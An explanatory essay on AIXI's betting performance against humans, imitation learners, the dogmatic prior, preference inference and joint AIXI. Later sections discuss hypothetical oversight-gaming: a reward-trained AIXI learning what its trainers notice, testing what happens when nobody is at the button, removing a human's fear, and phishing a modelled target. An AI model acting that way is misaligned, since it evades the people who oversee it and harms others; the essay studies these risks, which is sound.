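A human can win bets against AIXI, because the log loss bound limits how bad AIXI's forecasts can be but not how much it can lose by acting on them. Dai wanted a game that an ordinary person would win by an unlimited amount. His best attempt gives good reason to think AIXI would waste some bets, but not that its losses would grow forever.

### Bets on numbers that nobody can compute

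In 2009, Dai accepted Yudkowsky's argument about log loss, provided that forecasters must express their beliefs in notation that some program can evaluate. He imagined a human who believes the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), in a game where correctly guessing 0 pays BB(101). The expected payment for guessing 0 is BB(101)/BB(100). The human can't work out either number, but the ratio is greater than 1 because adding a state to the best 100-state machine would let it write one more 1 before halting. The human can therefore prove that guessing 0 is better than a certain payment of 1.

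Demski found it hard to see how such a belief could lead to action when nobody knows the actual utility. Dai replied that choosing A over B only requires a proof that A has the higher expected utility. He admitted that a person often can't prove this either way, and that he had no theory of what to do then. He noted that a similar idea was already used in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement.

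AIXI can also hold the belief in this example. Writing out a 100-state Turing machine takes about 1,700 bits, so a program of roughly that length can compute BB(100) and forecast 0 with probability 1/BB(100). Dai needed infinitely many Busy Beaver numbers to get beyond AIXI's hypotheses, because no single program can compute all of them.

Dai also claimed in the 2010 thread that symbols allow better predictions, which is harder to defend. If any notation is allowed, anyone can write "the probability of a 1 is 1 if the next bit is 1, and 0 otherwise", which always has a log loss of zero but is useless. A symbolic forecast is informative only if its author can deduce something from it before the bit arrives, such as which of two bets is better.

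### The Busy Beaver game

Dai first proposed a game like this in 2008, under Yudkowsky's post *Complexity and Intelligence*, but Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that it was fair. The June 2009 version uses the numbers BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, doubling the number of states each time. Each number appears as a run of that many 1s followed by a 0. The first three numbers are 1, 4 and 13, so the first three zeros come at rounds 2, 7 and 21. The length of the next run is too large to write out in ordinary digits.

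Before each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if a 0 comes and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^(-100), about 10^(-30), whatever comes. The player's bets don't affect the sequence, so AIXI should bet on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2^(-100).

Dai's human always bets on 1. After the first three zeros she is behind, having earned 21 × 2^(-100) when someone betting on 0 would have earned 3. But in the fourth run she earns BB(8)/2^100, vastly more than the single payment of 1 she would get by betting on 0 until the zero arrived. She can prove the same of every later run without knowing its length, which she may never learn. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky guessed that even a civilization with unlimited space and time might never agree on a Busy Beaver number beyond about BB(20), and the sixth number in this game is BB(32).

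According to Dai, AIXI gives 0 too high a probability for quite a while after each zero because it averages over all the explanations that fit the data. Dai was replying to a 2010 commenter who couldn't see why, since the best explanation would be that everything is 1 apart from the zeros already seen. Dai agreed that this was the most probable explanation, but another explanation that fits adds a zero at round 2·BB(2^n), about when the new run becomes as long as the last. If the addition takes 30 bits to describe, this explanation has about 2^(-30) of the weight of the simpler one. AIXI then gives 0 a probability of about one in a billion, far above 2^(-100), and bets on it.

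AIXI's probability is practically zero at a round that is much harder to describe. A machine with 2^n states can write BB(2^n) ones. If d more bits were enough to get from BB(2^n) to BB(2^(n+1)), a machine with about 2^n + d states, plus a fixed number to interpret the extra bits, could write BB(2^(n+1)) ones. By definition, no machine with fewer than 2^(n+1) states can write that many, so d must be at least about 2^n. For n = 10, this is around a thousand bits. The table uses these figures and, as Dai did, treats AIXI's probability as 2^(-d) for d extra bits.

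| Round | Extra bits to describe it | AIXI's bet | Bit that comes | AIXI is paid | The human is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·BB(2^n) | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2^(-100) |
| An ordinary round, hard to describe | 500 | 1 | 1 | 2^(-100) | 2^(-100) |
| The real zero, for n = 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 2^(-100) | 2^(-100) |

The same commenter suggested that AIXI would break even by also betting on the next Busy Beaver number. If it did, its single payment of 1 would make up for everything it had wasted since the last zero. Dai doubled the number of states each time to prevent this. He wasn't sure whether the step from BB(2^n) to BB(2^n + 1) would take few enough bits for AIXI to be betting on 0 when the zero arrives.

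Fewer than 2^100 rounds in each run can have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, and each wasted bet costs 2^(-100), so AIXI loses less than about 1 per run. It may lose much less. The first 2^80 rounds after the last zero each take about 80 bits to describe, plus some overhead. If AIXI wastes only those bets, it loses about a millionth per run. But the sequence has infinitely many runs, and Dai concluded that AIXI does infinitely worse than the human.

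### What AIXI could learn from earlier runs

That conclusion requires AIXI to keep wasting bets in run after run, which it couldn't do if the sequence were all 1s. If the program that always forecasts 1 is ten bits long, AIXI's total log loss on that sequence is at most ten bits. Each time AIXI gives 0 a probability above 2^(-100), it adds at least 1.44 × 2^(-100) bits to that loss. It can therefore waste at most about 7 × 2^100 bets, which cost it about 7 in total, however long the game lasts.

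Hutter proved a related result: the probability that the universal mixture assigns to a wrong symbol at round n is at most 2^(2Km − K(n)), up to a constant factor. Km is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence up to that round, and K(n) is the length of the shortest program for the number n. For a sequence of 1s, Km is small, so a wrong symbol can get much probability only at rounds where n has a short program. In Dai's game, Km grows with every new Busy Beaver number, and the limit soon becomes too weak to be useful.

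AIXI has a record of where earlier zeros fell, so each new zero doesn't put it back where it started, though Dai seems to have assumed it does. One hypothesis might give 0 a probability of 2^(-30) at round 2·BB(2^n) in every run, while a second is identical except that it rules out 0 there. The second gains a little weight each time that round passes without a zero. If it takes 20 more bits to describe, it overtakes the first after about 15 billion runs. If AIXI compared only these two, it would stop betting on 0 at that round after about 67 billion runs.

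A hypothesis can avoid this gradual loss by predicting a zero there in only one run. But it then has to specify which run, and that alone takes more than 100 bits for all but finitely many runs. So AIXI should eventually stop wasting bets at 2·BB(2^n), and the same reasoning covers the other simple formulas on Dai's list. It may not cover rounds whose descriptions are short but take an extremely long time to compute. Dai gave no argument that AIXI loses an unlimited amount on these rounds, so his claim of an infinite loss remains unproven for this game.

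Dai also anticipated the objection that the losses become too rare because the runs grow so quickly. In his slower-growing variant, each number S(n+1) is the smallest integer that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier ones. (For the numbers to keep growing, it has to be the smallest such integer above S(n).) There are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of 100 bits or less, so they can't cover 2^101 consecutive integers, and S(n+1) is therefore at most S(n) + 2^101.

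But this makes the zeros predictable enough to bet on. A bettor could bet on 1 until the new run is longer than the last, then switch to 0 until the zero comes. In the kind of code that defines AIXI's weights, at most 2^100 numbers can have descriptions of 100 bits or fewer, and some of those numbers lie outside the stretch where she bets on 0. She therefore gives up less than 1 in guaranteed payments and wins 1 when the zero arrives. She gains at least a fixed amount per run over the person who always bets on 1, so her lead grows without limit. A short program can express her rule, so AIXI could learn it too.

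### A sequence that contradicts every guess

Dai's earlier counterexample, a being that always outputs the opposite of the bit the universal predictor guesses, does produce an unlimited loss. Yudkowsky compared it to repeatedly choosing between two doors, one hiding a lady and the other a tiger, where the tiger is always behind the door the predictor picks. Almost any other rule would do better, such as always taking the door on the right. But he maintained that the predictor's log loss would stay within a constant of a fair coin's.

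Suppose the fair-coin program is ten bits long, and the predictor must stake 1 at even odds on every bit and loses every bet. If it gives the bit it bets on a probability of 0.5 + ε, its expected gain is 2ε, and its log loss exceeds the fair-coin program's by at least 2.88ε bits. This extra loss can't exceed ten bits in total, so the ε's add up to less than 3.5. Over a million rounds, the predictor's expected gains therefore total at most 7, while it loses a million.

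With a small betting fee, the bound limits the predictor's losses again. If each bet has a fee of 0.01 and the predictor can decline, it bets only when ε is above 0.005. Each such bet adds at least 0.0145 bits to its log loss, so it makes fewer than 700 bets before it stops for good. Without the fee, its losses were unlimited only because it would stake 1 on even the smallest preference for one bit.

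The theorem Dai quoted in reply doesn't apply here. It compares the expected errors of Solomonoff prediction with those of a predictor that knows the true distribution. It depends on a property that *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states as dominance over every computable probability measure, and no computable measure describes the being's sequence well. Dai wrote that the guarantee holds if the input distribution is computable.

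Yudkowsky thought that good forecasts should generally lead to good decisions in less hostile environments, and asked whether there was "some more natural case". Dai proposed the Busy Beaver game in response.

The being can also win at the odds Dai chose for that game. Each round, it works out how a bettor using the universal predictor will bet, then outputs 1 if the bet is on 0, and 0 if the bet is on 1. The bettor never wins a bet on 0, but it keeps returning to them. If it bet only on 1 from some round onwards, the being would output only 0s, the universal predictor would learn this, and the bettor would go back to betting on 0. A human who always bets on 1 therefore gains 2^(-100) on the bettor infinitely many times.

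AIXI might escape this trap because its hypotheses can refer to its own actions. "The bit is the opposite of my bet" is a very short program, and it fits everything the being does. Once this program has nearly all the weight, AIXI can predict that a bet on 0 will lose and take the certain payment instead. Knowing the rule wouldn't help if AIXI were rewarded only for correct guesses, because the being would contradict those too.

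### Why good forecasts can lead to bad bets

In Dai's original game, the human's policy is a good way to bet but makes a terrible forecast. Someone who gave 1 a probability of 1 at every round would have an infinite log loss at round 2. To keep her loss finite, she has to give 0 some chance. Suppose she gives it a probability of 1/r² at the r-th round of each run, for r > 1. When the zero after the BB(8) ones arrives, she loses more than twice the base-2 logarithm of BB(8), a number of bits too large to write out. AIXI loses roughly the number of bits needed to describe BB(8), which is at most the hundred or so it takes to write out an eight-state machine, plus a modest overhead.

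AIXI achieves this by spreading small probabilities over rounds where a zero could plausibly fall. This keeps its log loss low, because a small probability is much better than none when the zero comes and adds almost no loss when it doesn't. If AIXI gives 0 a probability of 2^(-90) and a 1 comes, it loses about 10^(-27) bits. But if a bet on 0 pays 2^100 times as much as the certain alternative, 2^(-90) is about a thousand times the probability needed to justify the bet. The human avoids these bets because she can prove that skipping all of them is worthwhile, without estimating the probability of winning any one of them.

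### What the two sides conceded in 2010

When Dai linked to the game under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a commenter objected that the comparison was unfair because the human starts out knowing that the numbers are Busy Beavers and that they grow very fast, while AIXI starts with no information. Dai agreed that it is a deep problem how anyone could come to believe this without being told, much like the problem of telling a real halting oracle from an impostor. But he pointed out that people usually defend the universal prior by saying that, in a computable environment, it eventually does as well as any computable agent, even one with inside knowledge. Others in the thread had extended this claim to uncomputable environments, and he was using his example to argue against that extension.

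Dai's answer is fair, but there is a simpler one. Always betting on 1 requires no knowledge of Busy Beavers, although proving that it is the best strategy does. A program of a few bits, containing nothing about Busy Beavers, could place the same bets and earn the same amount.

The commenter also asked why AIXI should be judged by this one universe. Even if a human did better there, that would be no reason to expect her to do better across all possible uncomputable universes. Dai replied that he could improve AIXI by having it give some weight to Busy Beavers when it saw a series of growing numbers that no short computable rule explained. He first wrote that this would "surely" be an improvement across all uncomputable universes, then struck out the word and said he needed to think more carefully. The commenter answered that someone following this rule might see a long run of 1s and conclude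 that it was a Busy Beaver number, when it was really 3^^^3 minus his telephone number. Any improvement in one universe would make predictions worse in others that look similar.

Adding the new hypothesis can worsen AIXI's forecasts only very slightly. If it takes 1 percent of the total weight and leaves the rest in its old proportions, AIXI's total log loss rises by at most 0.0145 bits. The effect on bets could be larger. A player who mistook the telephone number for a Busy Beaver would bet on 1 when the zero came and miss a payment of 1. By Dai's estimate, that is more than AIXI wastes in a whole run. Which mistake matters more depends on how common each kind of universe is, and neither of them had a way to settle that.

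Another participant spent two days working through Yudkowsky's point about computable ways of predicting, then told him he was right and apologised for having defended the opposite view. This concession was about whether AIXI's forecasts are as good as a human's, which is separate from Dai's claims about bets.

In a concession to Dai about bets, Yudkowsky found it potentially convincing that an agent reasoning in a logical language might sometimes make better decisions than one using Solomonoff induction if the world contained uncomputable processes. This would happen where the agent could prove that one action had higher expected utility than another, provided its utility function also applied to models of the world written in symbols. But he still thought such an agent could not make better predictions of what it would experience.

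Dai repeated that symbolic predictions could be better too. Another participant asked why an agent should want to make predictions at all, since they aren't directly about value, and doubted that the human idea of prediction belonged in the foundations of decision theory. Dai agreed and said he had argued about predictions only because Yudkowsky still seemed to treat predictions of sensory experience as fundamental.

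## If AIXI predicts a human's choices, does it make the same choices?

Even when AIXI can predict a human's choice, it makes the same choice only if that choice also maximises its own expected reward. The two can choose differently even if they forecast the same consequences for every action, because AIXI ranks the actions by its own expected reward. AIXI can also make all the same choices as the human while having different forecasts and different goals.

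### Ordering a drink

Suppose AIXI and a human each order a drink every morning. AIXI has learned that she orders tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3. Its own reward is 1 if it orders coffee and 0 if it orders tea, whatever she does. The expected rewards are

tea: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0

coffee: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1

AIXI orders coffee. It predicts her order accurately, but the same 0.7 and 0.3 appear in both lines and don't affect the comparison.

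Her order does matter if AIXI earns its reward by ordering the same drink as she does. The expected reward is then 0.7 for tea and 0.3 for coffee, so AIXI orders tea every morning. It still doesn't behave as she does, since she has coffee on three mornings in ten. If it copied her pattern by ordering tea at random 70 percent of the time, it would match her on only 58 percent of mornings (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

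If the human is AIXI's only hypothesis, ν_H replaces ξ in the action rule, but the rewards and the maximum don't change. Suppose the human and AIXI are each choosing a drink for a guest. She thinks the guest would stay awake with probability 0.9 after coffee and 0.2 after tea, and AIXI uses her probabilities. She wants the guest to sleep, so she serves tea. AIXI receives a reward of 1 if the guest stays awake, so it serves coffee.

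Her opinions can still affect AIXI's choice in this case, because percepts include rewards and ν_H forecasts those too. If she mistakenly thinks AIXI gets its reward when the guest falls asleep, AIXI will serve tea.

### Agents that act on their forecasts

An imitator does reproduce her pattern, because it uses its forecast of her next action to choose its own. Its hypotheses are policies, rules that give each possible action a probability after each history. Bayes's rule adjusts the weight of each policy π as it does for AIXI's hypotheses. After a history h, the imitator takes action a with probability

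Σ w_π(h) π(a | h)

This formula contains no reward. Once the weight is on policies that order tea with probability 0.7, the imitator orders tea on about seven mornings in ten.

Michael Cohen proposed an agent of this kind in *Just Imitate Humans?*, as a safer alternative to building a superhuman agent. A group of people would live in a house with a computer that showed them images, videos and other files. What they typed would count as their actions, and everything in between as observations. He suggested finding the single most probable policy and freezing it after enough data. In the comments, he described a version that keeps the whole mixture and continues to learn.

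Before each action, this version calculates the expected information gain from seeing what the humans would do. If the gain is above a threshold ε, the humans choose the action and the weights change. Otherwise the imitator draws an action from its mixture. The expected gain is a weighted average, over all the policies, of the extra log loss from using the mixture's forecast when that policy is the true one. No term in the average is negative, so whenever the imitator acts, the extra loss for the humans' actual policy is at most ε divided by that policy's weight. With a threshold of 0.001 bits and a weight of 0.1, the limit is 0.01 bits. An imitator of the tea drinker would then order tea with a probability between about 0.64 and 0.75.

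A commenter noticed that the imitator might contradict itself. One policy in the mixture might model the humans as having good weather that day and another as having bad weather, so an imitator that drew a new policy for each action could give different answers if asked about the weather twice. Cohen proposed drawing a whole run of actions together, which is equivalent to picking one policy and following it until the humans next take a turn. He acknowledged that answers given before and after a human's turn could still conflict.

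The same discussion compared the imitator with AIXI at phishing, for example tricking a particular person into opening a harmful file. An AIXI with a perfect model of that person could test messages on the model and send the one that worked best. The imitator models its trainer, so it knows the target only as well as the trainer does. Cohen agreed that AIXI would be much better at such tasks. AIXI uses its predictions of a person to pursue its own goal, while the imitator does what the person it models would do.

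*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) formally studies how to imitate a human so that events unfold much as they would have if the human had been acting the whole time. This is hard to guarantee because one mistake can lead to completely different events. An imitator with a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step has only about a 37 percent chance of making none in 100 steps. Earlier work gave guidance for environments that restart. This paper presents the first formal results for an imitator whose environment never resets, and the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments.

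An imitator can meet this standard without sharing the human's reasons. For example, someone who likes tea and someone whose doctor has forbidden coffee may order the same drinks, in which case the same policy describes both.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggests that the imitator may acquire something like her reasons anyway. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should end up approximating the planning process as well as its results. The post's writer told Cohen that the worry was superhuman planning, which is probably simpler to describe than human planning. Cohen replied that a Bayesian imitator would immediately eliminate any hypothesis on which the human was a superhuman planner, because such a planner would have done drastic things that she never did. The writer called this a very good argument, but had in mind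 a neural network, which might learn planning in general before it learned the limits of human planning.

Cohen's reply is convincing for the exact mixture, where a policy loses weight as soon as it predicts the wrong actions, but less so for a network that doesn't keep separate hypotheses with separate weights. Cohen and Hutter later replied to six arguments, including this one, that imitators could threaten human survival, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025).

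### A prior that dictates the choice

AIXI can also follow a human's policy because its prior makes every alternative look disastrous. Jan Leike and Hutter prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with what they call the dogmatic prior. They assume finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and discounting that keeps AIXI's total future reward finite. A policy's value is its expected discounted reward from the present onwards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

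The theorem starts from any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any number ε greater than 0. It says that there is another universal mixture, ξ′, under which π's next action is the only optimal one after every history that meets two conditions:

1. Every action so far has been the one π prescribes.
2. The value of continuing with π, calculated with ξ, is greater than ε.

A policy in this theorem prescribes exactly one action after each history, so we would first have to replace someone who orders tea with probability 0.7 by a program that determines her order each morning. The value in the second condition is π's expected reward under ξ, which may differ from the reward π would receive in AIXI's actual environment.

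To build ξ′, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, an outcome they call hell. The new mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. If ε is 0.1, the punishing environment gets about 90.9% of the belief and ξ gets about 9.1%.

Suppose π orders tea every morning. According to ξ, always ordering tea has a value of 0.2 and always ordering coffee has a value of 0.9. Under ξ′ the values are

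tea: 0.909 × 0.2 + 0.091 × 0.2 = 0.2

coffee: 0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 0.9 = 0.08

AIXI therefore orders tea, although coffee has more than four times the value of tea under ξ. If the value of tea fell to 0.05, below ε, AIXI would order coffee because it would have little to lose.

AIXI follows the human's policy because it expects to get no reward ever again if it deviates. It doesn't need to share her taste for tea or her forecasts. The same construction would work for a policy of ordering coffee or doing nothing.

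This bias can last forever, even though data would soon correct an equally strong bias about the weather. While AIXI orders tea, the punishing environment and ξ give the same probability to everything AIXI observes, so their relative weights never change. A single coffee followed by any reward above 0 would rule out the punishing environment, but AIXI never orders one. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of other actions.

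They show that if AIXI has a fixed final cycle, any policy can be uniquely optimal for its whole life under some prior. Only finitely many histories are then possible, so ε can be set below π's value after every one of them. Another prior makes all policies equally good over a fixed lifetime. Its universal machine combines AIXI's actions with random bits before the environment receives them, so no action changes the expected reward. An AIXI with this prior would copy the human only if its tie-breaking rule happened to pick her actions.

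### What her choices leave open

Someone who saw only the orders couldn't tell whether an agent ordered tea because it liked tea, was imitating a tea drinker or feared coffee. The same problem arises with people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer about a person's goals from her behaviour. They assume the observer already predicts her actions perfectly, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing.

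They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce her actual policy. If she always orders tea, three compatible pairs are

| How she chooses | What she values | What she orders |
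|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Tea |
| Orders tea whatever the rewards are | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Tea |

A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R behave identically in every situation, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R. If a person maximises R by avoiding coffee, an observer who attributed −R to her would conclude that she consistently fails to get what she wants, and would bring her coffee to help. Her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, since a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards is compatible with all of them.

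Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest pair, as Solomonoff induction prefers shorter programs. A compatible pair determines the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. All three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic account of her tastes, habits and lapses is likely to be longer. Reversing both halves of that account also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity doesn't favour it over its opposite.

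The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. One could design a language that gives the correct pair a two-bit code, but only by knowing the correct pair in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about a person's goals or rationality, which observation can't supply. They suggest that humans share such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

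A detailed model of a person's brain would show how she makes her choices, not just what she chooses. That might help identify her goals, but someone would still have to decide which processes in her brain count as goals and which as mistakes. Predicting what she does is therefore not enough for AIXI to choose what she would want it to.

### Training AIXI with rewards

A human could avoid this problem of inference by giving AIXI its rewards herself. Armstrong proposed this in *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* because AIXI, in pursuit of reward, might destroy the computer that runs it. AIXI isn't one of its own hypotheses, so it cannot recognise that computer as itself. Armstrong suggested that a human could lower the reward whenever something dangerous came near, until AIXI became good at deflecting danger. The human could also reward AIXI for leaving a repair robot intact.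 AIXI would then behave as if it wanted to preserve itself, without having any concept of itself.

Armstrong made the same suggestion for other limitations. If the human knew of a button that cut AIXI's calculations short, for example, she could reward AIXI for pressing it at the right times. He claimed that statements about what AIXI would never do are often wrong as claims about its behaviour. He didn't claim that rewarding AIXI this way would necessarily work, and he said the human might need to be impossibly intelligent.

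Rob Bensinger argued against this kind of training in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for him and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI. When Xia proposes punishing AIXI for approaching dangers, Rob replies that this teaches AIXI to predict what the programmers think is deadly, not what is actually deadly. If AIXI expects them to overlook an unusual danger, it will expect no punishment and won't avoid the danger. Rob adds that AIXI might notice that punishments come only when someone's hands are near the button, and test what happens when nobody is there.

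We can work out how AIXI learns this by comparing two programs. One forecasts low reward whenever danger is near, and the other only when the human notices the danger. Suppose each leaves a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the second program is 30 bits longer. Their forecasts are the same for dangers she notices. Each danger she misses multiplies the odds in favour of the longer program by 99, or about 6.6 bits, so after five misses AIXI gives it more weight than the shorter one. If she never misses a danger in training, the shorter program keeps the greater weight, but only because the two programs' forecasts never differed.

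A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly objected that AIXI might learn that it is bad for a human to sense danger, then remove the human's fear and experiment with nuclear weapons. Someone replied that this was a "very valid point". Armstrong is still right that rewards can produce behaviour AIXI would not otherwise show, and in familiar situations the behaviour may be all that matters. Bensinger's objection applies when the human's judgement does not match the real danger. In those situations, AIXI makes the choice the human would want only if the human would notice and reward it.

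Another commenter described training as an indirect way of choosing a prior, and thought the designers should generally decide which prior they want and build it in directly. The dogmatic prior shows that a built-in prior could make AIXI follow a chosen policy, whether that policy is good or bad.

Towards the end of the dialogue, Xia makes an argument similar to Yudkowsky's remark that the human is in there somewhere. A large enough AIXI contains a copy of Rob, so some pattern of rewards should get it to use what Rob knows. Rob answers that AIXI will rely on this copy only if the copy predicts AIXI's observations better than every simpler program. Training on survivable damage may never produce observations that show the copy is better at predicting fatal damage. The bound on log loss doesn't help, because a single fatal mistake adds few bits to the loss.

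### When AIXI's own actions fall under its forecasts

AIXI forecasts the human's order but doesn't assign a probability to its own, because its hypotheses take its actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses a universal mixture to forecast actions and percepts together as one sequence. Each of its hypotheses describes the agent as well as its surroundings, so Bayes's rule updates their weights after an action, before any percept arrives. Hypotheses that assigned the action a higher probability gain weight, and so their predictions about everyone else count for more.

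Suppose joint AIXI plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a human. If both cooperate, each receives 3, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player receives 0. (Dividing these rewards by 5 would put them between 0 and 1 without changing the choice.) The agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Either both players are the cooperative type and each cooperates with probability 0.9, or both are the selfish type and each cooperates with probability 0.1. Neither player's move affects the other's.

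An agent that doesn't update its weights on the action it is considering assigns a probability of 0.5 to the human cooperating, whichever action it considers. Its expected payoff is 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. For joint AIXI, cooperating would raise the weight of the cooperative hypothesis to 0.9 and the probability that the human cooperates to 0.82, while defecting would lower that probability to 0.18. Its expected payoff is 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting, so it cooperates.

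Evidential decision theory recommends the action you would most like to learn you had taken, while causal decision theory considers only what the action brings about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the evidential approach for agents that predict themselves as part of the universe they inhabit. Its main illustration is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Causal decision theory and classical game theory both recommend defecting, but an agent that expects its copy to decide as it does will cooperate.

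Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a simplicity prior favours worlds in which agents resemble each other, because a program that describes two similar agents can reuse most of its code. Their universal agent therefore starts out treating its own choices as some evidence about others' choices. This applies to a human only to the extent that she and the agent would share code, and they may share very little.

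This effect comes from hypotheses that describe the agent and the rest of the world together; forecasting one's own actions isn't enough to produce it. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a mixture that pairs every possible agent with every possible environment and multiplies their weights. In that mixture, the agent's actions provide no evidence about its environment, and the forecasts of percepts are essentially the same as AIXI's.

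Joint forecasting also weakens AIXI's learning guarantees. In an environment that repeats each action back as the percept, ordinary AIXI's total log loss stays below a constant. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture's total log loss on these percepts grows without limit. No program generates such a sequence, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to 1 lets the mixture learn any deterministic environment, but no one yet knows whether it can also learn environments that involve chance.

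Joint AIXI may not do what it predicts it will do, because it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, whereas an imitator samples an action from its predictions. For example, it could predict a 0.7 chance that it will order tea and then order coffee because it expects more reward from coffee. It would then treat that order as evidence about its own habits and, if its hypotheses link the two, about what the human will order next.
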